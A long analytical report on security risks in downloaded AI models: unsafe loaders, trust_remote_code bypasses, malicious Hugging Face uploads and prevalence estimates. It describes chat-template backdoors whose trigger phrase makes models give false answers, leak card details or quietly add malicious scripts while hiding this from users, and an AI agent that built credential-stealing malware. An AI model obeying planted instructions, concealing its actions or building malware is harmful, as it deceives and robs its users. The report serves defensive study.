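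They then built two demonstrations around a tiny model that multiplies its input by a number. In the first, the model reads a private file and sends it to the attacker when the victim asks for a prediction. Checking that the model loads safely would not detect this attack, because it happens when the model runs. In the second, the model downloads a malicious script and writes it to disk. The researchers found no TensorFlow operation that would run the script directly, so they arranged for the computer to run it later, during its normal start-up routine.

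These demonstrations may overstate the danger. Both use a TensorFlow feature called `py_function` to pass data through ordinary Python code. TensorFlow's documentation warns that a SavedModel does not include that code, so it is unclear how well the examples would work on another person's machine. The file-reading and file-writing operations are still a risk, since a model that can write to files an attacker chooses can do serious damage without running any Python.

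ONNX's standard operations are mainly mathematical, so an attacker can do less with an ONNX graph. Some programs that run ONNX models support custom operations, but the user has to install the code for those separately.

The better-documented risk comes from large ONNX models, which can keep their weights in separate files and refer to them by path. The ONNX library accepted paths leading outside the model's folder (CVE-2022-25882), so a malicious model could name a private file on the victim's machine as its weights, and the library would read it. The developers added a check, but it could be bypassed (CVE-2024-27318). To steal the file's contents, an attacker would also need a way to see what the program did with them, for example through a public service that loads users' models and returns the results.

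### Ollama's GGUF flaw

Loading a data-only file can still be dangerous if the loader relies on the file's description of its own contents without checking it. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer or server, had such a flaw, listed as CVE-2026-7482 and rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the security company that discovered the flaw, explains how it worked.

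The bug was in Ollama's code for quantisation, which converts a model's weights to a different precision, usually to make the model smaller. To convert a tensor, Ollama multiplied its dimensions to find how many numbers it should contain, then read that many from memory without checking that the file had supplied them.

If a GGUF file contains 24 bytes of data but describes its tensor as 2 by 3,000 instead of 2 by 3, the tensor should take up 24,000 bytes at 4 bytes per number. A program with this bug would read the 24 real bytes and then the next 23,976 bytes of memory, whatever they contained. In Cyera's demonstration, the file described a million numbers but contained only a fraction of them.

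Ollama then saved everything it had read as the weights of a new model. The neighbouring memory could include other users' messages, the instructions given to other models, and secret keys for online services. An attacker could have Ollama upload the new model to a machine they controlled, then recover the stolen data from the weights. Ollama requires no password by default, so anyone who could reach the server over a network could do this.

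The attacker got the contents of Ollama's memory, but not necessarily the ability to run commands on the machine. Any passwords or keys in that memory could still lead to further intrusions. Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers reachable from the public internet, though some may already have had the fix.

Ollama is written mainly in Go, which normally stops a program that tries to read beyond the end of its data. Ollama's conversion code used a Go feature named `unsafe`, which turns off that protection. Another program could open the same file harmlessly. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026), an analysis written by the researcher Matt Suiche's AI agent, states that the original C++ loader for GGUF checks that enough of the file remains for each read and stops if it doesn't.

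The C++ code that loads GGUF files has had serious bugs. In one llama.cpp flaw, CVE-2024-21802, a malicious GGUF file could make the loader write beyond the memory reserved for its data. Such a bug can let an attacker run code, even though GGUF files contain no instructions for the loader to follow.

Updating fixes a bug like Ollama's, but users have to know that they need the update. Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama's developers sent back a proposed fix on 25 February. Cyera warned them that users wouldn't realise the update was urgent unless the developers labelled it as a security fix. The public CVE entry did not appear until 1 May. The entry, quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), lists all versions before 0.17.1 as affected.

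A simpler format reduces the risk of such bugs because its loader needs less code. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the safetensors library has about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for the HDF5 library, which has also had memory bugs. Line counts are a crude measure, but a security reviewer can read 400 lines closely in a day.

### How much pickle is still in use?

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of model formats on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, looking at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last measurement, from March 2025, 44.9 percent of the 16,661 such repositories contained pickle files, and 21 percent offered their models only as pickle. The pickle-only repositories received more than 400 million downloads a month. They included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft,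 NVIDIA and Intel.

Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had another 1.7 billion downloads a month. Many users of these repositories probably never loaded the pickle version, because Hugging Face's Transformers library loads safetensors when possible. The 400 million figure is therefore a better guide to exposure. However, it counts downloads rather than people, and an automated system may download the same model many times.

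In *DITTO*, a more recent study, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 new repositories, created between July 2025 and June 2026, that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3 percent. The most popular of these files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age, including old models that people still use, while Qin and colleagues left out everything created before July 2025. Their results therefore don't show that pickle's share fell from 44.9 to 9.3 percent in a year. The two figures are consistent with most new publishers avoiding pickle while many older pickle models remain in use. Repeating the first survey would show how quickly the older models are disappearing.

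The two surveys also identified formats differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions, which can mislead because publishers use some extensions, such as `.bin`, for more than one format. Qin and colleagues started with extensions but then used Hugging Face's scan results or tested the files themselves. Of 10,125 suspected pickle files, 580 (about 6 percent) turned out not to need pickle. If the earlier survey had a similar error rate, its main finding would still hold.

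Hugging Face now describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on its hub. In April 2026 it handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body that oversees PyTorch, and said it was working with PyTorch's developers to make safetensors available within PyTorch. This could reduce the number of new pickle files, since many researchers use whatever format PyTorch's save function produces. Models already published as pickle files will stay in that format unless someone converts them.

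## What else in a model download can run code or carry hostile instructions?

A model whose weights are in safetensors format can still run an attacker's code, because the download may include Python files or a configuration file that makes the loading program fetch Python files. The download may also include a chat template that adds hidden instructions to the text the model reads.

### `auto_map` and `trust_remote_code`

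When a model comes with its own Python code, the publisher adds an `auto_map` entry to `config.json` that names the file Transformers should import and the class in it to use when building the network. Python runs a file's top-level code on import, so malicious code there runs before the program loads any weights. If the file also contains a valid network definition, the model works normally afterwards.

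An `auto_map` entry can point to a class in a different repository, so the model's own page may show no Python files. Specifying an exact revision of the model doesn't determine the version of the code, which has a separate setting.

The `trust_remote_code` setting is off by default, and if a model needs its own code, Transformers either won't load it or prompts the user for permission. *Custom models*, an older Hugging Face guide, presents the setting as a way to ensure that users have read the code and trust its author, but the library can't check either.

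Sometimes a tool's developer gives permission on the user's behalf to run code that comes with a model. The llama.cpp change *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for orig model run* turned on the `trust_remote_code` setting in a script, partly to avoid the prompt that asks the user to confirm. Anyone who runs the script on a stranger's model runs the stranger's code without being asked first.

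### How Diffusers missed its own check

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models, also has the `trust_remote_code` setting. An image generator usually combines several networks, and the code that runs them in order is its pipeline. Users can replace the standard pipeline with a custom one from another repository. Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers could run custom code even if the user had set `trust_remote_code` to False.

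The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), describes three ways this could happen and gives them a single number, CVE-2026-44513:

- A user loaded a model from one repository and a pipeline from another. Diffusers looked for custom code in the model's repository, then ran the code from the pipeline's repository.
- A user loaded a model already on disk with a pipeline from the hub. Diffusers had no model to download, so it never reached the check.
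- A user loaded a model already on disk that contained its own Python files. Diffusers again skipped the check and ran them.

The developers had mistakenly put the check in the function that downloads models. A downloaded Python file does no harm until something runs it, and Diffusers could run custom code without calling the download function. The developers moved the check into the function that loads all custom code, whether from the hub or the user's disk. All three cases now produce an error.

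In the first two cases, the user had to name the attacker's repository, but a related flaw, CVE-2026-44827, required only an ordinary loading command. According to GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026), the download function skipped the check because the user had not requested a custom pipeline. A later step searched for one anyway, using a faulty rule, and could find and run a file planted by an attacker. GCVE's copy of the advisory is marked "withdrawn", but the flaw has its own CVE number and the same update fixes it.

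OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* describes another problem fixed in 0.38.0. Diffusers checked a model's files during the download and later loaded them from a cache folder. The folder's contents could change in between, so Diffusers could run a file it had not checked.

HOL's *Diffusers* (2026), an entry in a tracker of software flaws, does not list CVE-2026-44513 as exploited. That is mildly reassuring, but a victim would have seen no warning and so might not have noticed the attack or reported it.

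### Configuration entries that chose what to run

Transformers had similar failures. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), published on 3 June, concerns LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. Loading LightGlue also loads a second model's configuration, and for that step Transformers took `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded `config.json`, overriding the user's choice. An attacker could write "true" in the file and have Transformers run Python code that the user had explicitly refused. Version 5.5.0 fixes this.

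The other flaw, CVE-2026-4372, came from a feature for speeding up models. Language models spend much of their time on attention, the calculation that relates each token to the others, and Transformers can download faster versions of this calculation, called kernels, as Python packages. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, explains it in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. Transformers copied every entry in `config.json` into its own settings, including an internal one that selected the kernel. If an attacker's file set this entry to a repository's name, Transformers downloaded the package and imported it without checking `trust_remote_code`.

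GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security lists only versions from 4.56.0 up to 5.3.0, and only on machines with the optional `kernels` package. Pluto Security's account is probably more accurate because it traces the flaw to a particular change in the code.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in the roughly six months before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. The smaller figure is a better guide to how many installations an attacker could have reached, because the attack required `kernels`. Pluto Security argues that this requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because machines with `kernels` are often production systems that hold valuable credentials. That may be true of the affected machines, but the requirement still left far fewer machines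 exposed.

Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after the report. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a list of kernel repairs, and the public CVE entry appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly downloads.

The update blocks the internal entry and one like it, and requires `trust_remote_code` for kernels outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted entries to a list of forbidden ones. It also recommends loading models in an isolated environment with no credentials and no outgoing network access, which limits the damage when a check fails.

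### What a chat template can do

Suppose a company runs a cooking assistant and instructs the model to discuss only food. These standing instructions are called the system prompt. A user asks how long to boil an egg. The chat template writes a marker that opens the system prompt, then the company's instructions, then a marker that opens the user's turn, then the question. The model continues this text. The serving program runs the template for every request.

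Most templates use Jinja2, a language that web developers use to generate pages. Jinja2 has conditions and loops, and without restrictions a template can also reach Python's own functions. llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, lacked these restrictions, so a template inside a GGUF file could run commands on the victim's machine (CVE-2024-34359). The developers fixed the flaw in 2024 by using a restricted engine. Such restrictions need maintenance, and Transformers 5.22.2 strengthened its own, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026).

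A restricted engine can't stop a template from adding text, because templates are meant to add text. Legitimate templates insert role markers, tool descriptions and sometimes default instructions, and use conditions to decide what to include. An attacker can use the same features to insert their own instructions.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe a template that does this only when the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, called the trigger. If T is the original template, m the conversation and h the hidden instruction, the altered template T′ produces:

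T′(m) = h followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains the trigger;

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

Because of the second line, the altered template produces the same output as the original until someone uses the trigger. A company could test the model on thousands of questions and find nothing wrong. When the trigger appears, the template inserts the hidden instruction before the operator's system prompt, in a position that models learn to treat as authoritative, and the user sees only the model's reply.

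An attacker can download a GGUF file, replace the template, leave the weights unchanged and upload the result, all without access to the model's training or the victim's machines. Original publishers usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers make many of the smaller GGUF versions that people run at home, so an unfamiliar uploader is not unusual.

### The tests on eighteen models

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 openly published models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger phrase. This let them separate the effect of the attack from that of the phrase, since "please answer precisely" might change a model's answers on its own.

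In the first experiment, each model answered 500 factual questions under each of the four conditions, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. One question was what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him. With the original template, a model correctly answered that he wanted Tesla to become a priest, but with the attack active, it answered that he wanted him to become a doctor. In the second experiment, the trigger was "include references if relevant", and the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker.

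| What the researchers measured | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Replies with the attacker's address in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| Replies with the address in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Replies with the address in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

Neither the trigger nor the altered template made much difference on its own. In the first experiment, accuracy with only one of them present stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original on average.

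Larger models generally followed the hidden instruction more reliably. Among the Llama models, accuracy under attack was 19.2 percent for the smallest and 0.2 percent for the largest. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models better at following instructions also follow malicious ones better, but acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3-4B, which still answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly under attack.

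The paper claims to cover four inference engines, the programs that run a model, but the researchers compared them on only three of the 18 models. With each engine (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), accuracy under attack was below 10 percent on all three models. There is good reason to expect similar results elsewhere, since any engine that uses the altered template gives the model the same poisoned text.

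The success rates apply only to requests that contain the trigger, and how often that happens depends on how well the attacker predicts users' wording. Two of the researchers work for Pillar Security, which has a commercial interest in the problem. But *BadTemplate* (2026), a study by a separate group, also plants instructions in the system prompt through the template.

### When the model can act

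A false answer does harm only if someone relies on it, but an AI agent can do harm directly, because it is a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools.

Fogel and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With the trigger present, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 60.9 percent of cases for Mistral-8B, 68.9 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2 percent for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8 percent. Many of Qwen3's failures to carry out the attacker's goal arose in its written reasoning, where it often concentrated on the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction, or ran out of space before acting. The researchers call this an artefact and not a safety property. That is reasonable because Qwen3 rarely refused outright, but ignoring the instruction still protected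 the user in those cases.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded in 83 percent of cases with Mistral-8B but only 33.5 percent with GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool 17.2 percent of the time even with the original template, so the attack roughly doubled that rate.

Common defences against hostile instructions had little effect. Several mark emails, web pages and tool results as untrusted, which doesn't help when the hostile text is in the system prompt. One defence reduced Mistral-8B's rate to 36.2 percent, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

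The researchers also gave altered models to two real agent programs. In the first demonstration, a web-browsing agent bought two items from a mock shop using invented card details. When the payment form appeared, the agent ran a line of JavaScript that sent the name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. The agent did this in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it.

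The second program was OpenHands, a coding agent that can edit files and use the command line. When the user asked it to make a web application "production ready", it did the work and also added a link to the attacker's script, which would run in the browser of anyone who visited the site. It didn't mention the link in its explanation to the user. In five trials without the trigger phrase, the agent added nothing suspicious. These samples are too small to estimate a success rate, but they show that the attack can work in real agent software.

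A restricted template engine would not have stopped either attack, because the template ran no commands. It changed what the model read, and the agent then acted with permissions the user had already given it. Fogel and colleagues chose not to test more destructive instructions. Since the coding agent can use the command line, an attacker could also try to make it delete files or install software.

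### Can users be expected to protect themselves?

LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, told Fogel and colleagues in June 2025 that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download. Hugging Face decided the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. A broader version of this reply is that nothing happens unless the user chooses to trust some code or run a command.

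The reply is reasonable when someone turns on `trust_remote_code` for a stranger's model after reading the warning, or copies a command from a model's page. It also applies to the malware Düzgün found in GGUF files, because that malware needed a separate step to run.

It doesn't fit the Diffusers and Transformers flaws. Users had left the setting off or explicitly set it to False, and the libraries ran the code anyway. Users could only have avoided this by not loading the model, and Hugging Face had told them that the setting made loading safe enough.

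Chat templates have no equivalent setting, and users rarely have a reason to read them. The attack adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. Someone who gives an agent access to payment details or a command line takes a risk, which they can reduce by requiring approval for sensitive actions. But a user who approves a purchase has not agreed to the theft of their card number.

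A hub is much better placed than its users to review templates. In April 2026, Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct chat templates in them. Reviewers at the hub could examine each template once and then check only new ones, whereas users who check their own downloads each repeat the same work.

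## What malicious model files have been found, and how common are they?

Security researchers have found several hundred models on Hugging Face that contain hostile code or instructions, among several million uploads. Many of these were tests by other researchers. Criminals have uploaded working malware too, but none of the main reports documents a theft or other loss that began with a malicious model. Rates calculated from published counts range from 1.5 to about 13,000 bad models per million, because the people counting looked for different things.

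### JFrog's hundred models

In early 2024 JFrog, a company that sells tools for storing and checking software, reported around 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. It had been scanning every new upload several times a day. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* focuses on a PyTorch file from an account named baller423. Loading the file opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

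JFrog couldn't establish who made the file. The payload connected to an address on a South Korean research network, which suggests a researcher made it, though an intruder could have been using someone else's machine there. JFrog then connected to the attacker's server from a honeypot, a decoy computer with fake secrets. The connection lasted a day, and nobody sent a command.

An account named star23 uploaded more models with the same payload but different addresses. One of its pages told visitors not to download the model, which a criminal would be unlikely to do. Users reported another star23 model as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. These reports show only that somebody noticed the payload, although JFrog takes them as a sign that the users were victims.

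JFrog describes the 100 models inconsistently. It says it counted only models with "real, harmful payloads", but later says that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to show that their code would run. One just opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog's own team had also uploaded a test model. According to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024), a copy of an Ars Technica report, most of the 100 appeared to be harmless demonstrations. Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*, a Russian news item about the same finds, reports that the researchers considered 10 of the models truly malicious. Ten is a better estimate than 100 of the number of serious threats JFrog found.

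### The nullifAI files

In February 2025 ReversingLabs, which sells malware detection, described two more repositories with reverse shells in PyTorch files. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either as unsafe, and ReversingLabs named the technique "nullifAI". Both pickles were broken shortly after the payload, so the payload would run before loading reached the broken part.

However, few people could have run these files by accident. Their maker had compressed them in the 7z format instead of ZIP, so PyTorch's ordinary loading function couldn't open them. A victim would have had to unpack the archive and load the pickle separately. The repositories also didn't imitate any popular model. ReversingLabs concluded that they looked like a proof of concept, a demonstration that a method works. One repository was called ballr7, which resembles the names JFrog had found a year earlier, so the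 same person may have made both sets.

ReversingLabs reported the files on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), screenshots of the deleted pages suggest that the files had been online for more than eight months. The reverse shell may have gone unnoticed for so long because hardly anyone downloaded the files, but neither account gives a download count. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* repeats the assessment that the files were a proof of concept, although its headline suggests a much more serious problem.

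*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, an undated post on a personal website, describes a file that would have been more dangerous to an ordinary user. PyTorch could load it normally, and the repository's configuration file labeled it as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. Hugging Face's scanners either reported no problem or had not finished checking it.

### Rapid7's PyTorch files

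*From .pth to p0wned*, a report by the security company Rapid7 last updated in July 2026, describes four PyTorch files from one Hugging Face account and analyses three of them. Loading any of the three ran a command that fetched and installed a complete remote-control program for Linux, which seems less likely to be an experiment than a reverse shell. The program was built with VShell, a tool that security testers originally used to control computers during authorised exercises, but that criminals and a suspected Chinese state group have since adopted. One of the three files fetched the program from the same Hugging Face account.

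All three analysed files were too small to be useful models. Two were 495 bytes long, enough for fewer than 250 weights at 2 bytes each, and the third was 1,583 bytes. Anyone who wanted a working model would have noticed immediately, so the attacker may have meant the files for systems that load models automatically, or for machines they had already broken into, where a command run by PyTorch would attract less attention. Rapid7 hints at the second possibility when it compares the method to "living off the land", which means attacking a computer with software already installed on it.

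Hugging Face was already showing a warning beside the files. Rapid7 gives no download count and identifies neither a victim nor the attacker. VShell does not help identify the attacker, because modified copies circulate freely.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI published Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May an imitation named Open-OSS/privacy-filter was the top trending repository on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the imitation's page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run `loader.py` or, on Windows, a small script that started the same process.

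The malicious code was in the script, not the weights. The script first printed fake training output to look like a real model loader. It then called a function, supposedly to verify the download, that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows this installed an infostealer, a program that sends passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots to the attacker. On Linux and macOS the command failed silently. The attacker could change the command at any time without touching the repository, so inspecting the repository couldn't show what the script would do later.

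The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", and its evidence about the likes is strong. Of the 667 accounts, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The evidence about the downloads is less direct, but 244,000 in 18 hours is

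244,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 13,600 an hour, or nearly four every second,

for an account with no reputation. A program can download a file repeatedly without running it, so the figure reveals almost nothing about how many people ran the script.

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same loader on 24 April, so the campaign had been running for about two weeks. HiddenLayer found that a server used in the attack had distributed a different program, which contacted a machine known from an earlier campaign to spread the ValleyRAT malware. The Hacker News reports that researchers attribute ValleyRAT only to Silver Fox, a Chinese criminal group. Criminals often share or rent servers, so this is weak evidence that Silver Fox was responsible, and HiddenLayer says only that the campaigns are "possibly linked".

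Whoever did it, this was ordinary crime using an AI model as bait. Infostealers are very common. The security company KELA counted about 3.9 million infected machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Choosing safetensors would not have protected anyone who followed the fake page's instructions.

### An agent that attacked itself

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a campaign, described by JFrog on 24 November 2026, in which an AI agent appears to have done most of the attacker's work. The agent, ARTEX, is a program for attacking computer systems, and in this case it used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It published what looked like a small Llama model, but the files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. An `auto_map` entry pointed to the malicious Python code, and two pickle files contained the same payload.

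Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test. It sent whatever it found to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, where JFrog could read it. The agent had published its own OpenAI key, database password and task list. JFrog also learned that the agent was running a phishing server, a website for tricking people into giving up their passwords.

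Five hours later the same account published a fake Mistral model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its payload searched for stored models, the Hugging Face cache and the settings of several databases, which suggests that the attacker was targeting one particular model-serving company. Such an attack could succeed even with few downloads, because the attacker would need only one of the company's machines to load the file.

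Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Two were complete fake models, nine tested how a loading program would react to malformed files, and two were for receiving stolen data, so a count of "13 malicious repositories" would overstate the campaign's size. JFrog found no data from a real victim and couldn't identify the person directing the agent. The phishing server makes a harmless experiment less likely, but the campaign could still have been an authorised test of someone's defences.

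### Mir2k and timdedid

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, writing for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files. Düzgün found five malicious repositories, all GGUF, from two accounts. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

An account named Mir2k published two of them and received 1,946 of the downloads. Both were "uncensored" models, which people alter so that they refuse fewer requests. The attacker prepared them in stages:

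- Each file had a Windows program hidden after the last tensor from the start, but its chat template was normal. The model worked, and nothing in its replies mentioned the hidden program.
- On 26 November, days after the upload, the attacker replaced both templates. The new ones told the model to begin every reply with a command. If a user pasted this into PowerShell, the Windows command line, it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it.

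The hidden program, called ollie, could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. It also mined cryptocurrency for the attacker when the computer was idle. Because the attacker waited to change the template, anyone who read it during the first few days would have found nothing wrong. Düzgün found no earlier public report of this combination.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. Because many questions begin with "What is", the instruction would have appeared often. The attack could work only if the model was part of an agent with PowerShell access. Düzgün could not recover everything the script would have installed, so its final purpose is unknown.

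Reports differ on when Mir2k uploaded its files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) says the account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Two held the malicious models, and the other 12 were empty and named after models that people expected companies to release. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese news report, dates the first malicious model to 14 November and the second to 16 November. Both reports rely on Malspark's research, so one of them may contain a mistake. Both reports date the attacker's change to the templates to 26 November, which is about four days after the upload by ThreatRoundup's dates and 10 to 12 days after by Gigazine's.

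Düzgün, ThreatRoundup and Gigazine all say that the first uploads already contained the hidden program, but 黃, a Hong Kong reporter, writes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that they were completely clean. Düzgün is the best source because Düzgün examined the files. Anyone who downloaded a model early may therefore still have the program on their disk, even though their copy of the template contains no reference to it.

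Both accounts of whether the models are still online can be right, because they describe different dates. Düzgün found all five available on 27 November, and 黃 reports that Hugging Face had removed them by 29 November, when they had 2,807 downloads. The count rose by 379 in those two days, after Düzgün had published a warning, and some of the new downloads probably came from other researchers who wanted to examine the files.

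### What the scan's rates mean

The five repositories can be divided by either of Düzgün's totals:

5 ÷ 3,273,389 ≈ 1.5 per million repositories;

5 ÷ 226,310 ≈ 2.2 per 100,000 GGUF repositories.

The GGUF figure is more useful to someone choosing a GGUF model, because the larger total includes millions of repositories in other formats. But the five repositories contained only three different models and involved only two attackers, so another active attacker could quickly have doubled the rate.

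Neither figure is the rate of all malicious models on Hugging Face. Düzgün's method detects hostile templates and hidden data in GGUF files. It would not find a reverse shell in a pickle, a script like the one in the fake Privacy Filter, or altered weights. It could also miss a template whose hostile instructions resembled ordinary ones. The scan covered only what was online that day. Hugging Face had disabled the ARTEX repositories two days earlier and the fake Privacy Filter in May, so neither could have appeared in the results.

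### Why other counts are so much higher

*Models Are Codes* (2024) reports on three months of scanning a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The researchers used automatic analysis followed by manual review, and found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets. Of the models, 76 used pickle and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Their publication dates ran from March 2022 to June 2024. The study's figures for file formats imply a total of about 659,000 models, or roughly 140 malicious models per million.

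Two larger counts come from security companies. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models.

| Source of the count | What it counted | Found | Examined | Rate per million |
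|---|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün | Repositories with hostile GGUF templates or hidden programs | 5 | 3,273,389 | 1.5 |
| *Models Are Codes* | Models with malicious code | 91 | About 659,000 | About 140 |
| JFrog, cited by Trend Micro | Models with malicious code | 400 | Over 1 million | Under 400 |
| Protect AI, cited by The Next Web | Models with an unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | Over 4 million | Under 13,000 |

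The Protect AI figure is nearly 9,000 times Düzgün's, but the two figures measure different things. A pickle file can be "unsafe" because it calls a function that an attacker could misuse, even if its author had a good reason to call it. Cohen, in *JFrog and Hugging Face Join Forces to Expose Malicious ML Models*, calls false alarms a serious problem for model scanning and claims that JFrog's scanner reduces them by 96 percent. JFrog sells that scanner, but if the claim is even roughly right, the 51,700 flagged models probably include many false alarms.

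Casey and colleagues call a model malicious if it performs any dangerous operation, such as opening a network connection or running a command. Under that definition, the file that opened a calculator counts as malicious, just like one that steals passwords. The definition is reasonable for testing a scanner, which can't determine the author's intent, but it overstates how many files were made to do harm.

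The counts also can't be used to tell whether the problem is growing, because the companies counted different things and the hub itself grew by millions of models. Although the counts rise from about 100 to 400 to 51,700, and The Next Web writes that the problem "has scaled" since 2024, measuring a trend would take one definition and one scanner, applied to uploads from each year.

Some attackers use Hugging Face without publishing a malicious model. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a fake antivirus app that downloaded its malicious code from a repository on the site. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a campaign against JavaScript programmers that used the site to distribute malware and store stolen data. These attacks didn't put people who download models at risk,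 so they don't belong in an estimate of malicious models.

### From downloads to victims

Downloading a malicious model does not necessarily make someone a victim, as the Mir2k case shows. Only models downloaded on or after 26 November contained the hostile template; earlier copies had the normal one. The user also had to be on Windows and paste a strange command from the top of the model's replies into PowerShell. The download count of 1,946 on 27 November includes earlier copies, automated downloads and repeated downloads by the same person. The number of victims could be zero, and is very unlikely to be near 1,946.

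The user has to do much less to trigger a file that runs its payload when loaded, so a larger share of its downloads could lead to an infection. But the reports on the reverse shells and the VShell files give no download figures. The largest published figure for any case is for the fake Privacy Filter, and that figure is also the least believable.

The lack of documented losses is only weak evidence that there were none. An infostealer works silently, and someone whose account is emptied a month later has little reason to connect the theft with a model they once tried. Companies that trace an intrusion to a model may prefer not to announce it. The clearest victim of a hostile upload so far is Hugging Face, where the July 2026 intrusion began with a dataset, not a model.

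The attackers in these cases wanted passwords, money or control of the machine. None of the reports describes a payload that altered or erased the victim's other models. An attacker with a reverse shell could have done so by hand, but nothing suggests that anyone tried.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that profit from concern about malicious models. JFrog and ReversingLabs end their reports by recommending their own products, and Düzgün promotes a free scanner. Their technical descriptions are still fairly reliable, because they publish hashes that other researchers can check, and Hugging Face confirmed several findings by removing the files. Their claims about the scale of the threat deserve more caution, because a company can make its product seem more necessary by choosing a broad definition of "unsafe", quoting a download count it knows to be doubtful, or describing a researcher's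 test as an attack.

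## How well do scanners and restricted loaders work?

Restricted loaders stop malicious pickle files more reliably than scanners do, but they also refuse many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues tested two tools of each kind on 84 malicious files. Both loaders stopped all of them, while one scanner missed 9 and the other missed 40. In the same test, one loader refused 20 percent of the harmless models and the other refused 38 percent.

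### Forbidden lists and approved lists

A typical model scanner reads a pickle file's opcodes without running them and compares the names of the callables the file would import with a denylist, a list of forbidden callables. It warns the user of any match, and the user decides what to do. A restricted loader checks each callable while loading the file and blocks any that are not on an allowlist, a list of approved callables.

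Either tool would catch the 35-byte example from Python's manual, the scanner because `system` is on its denylist and the restricted loader because `system` is not on its allowlist. If a file uses a dangerous function that nobody has thought to list, the scanner lets the file through, but the loader blocks it.

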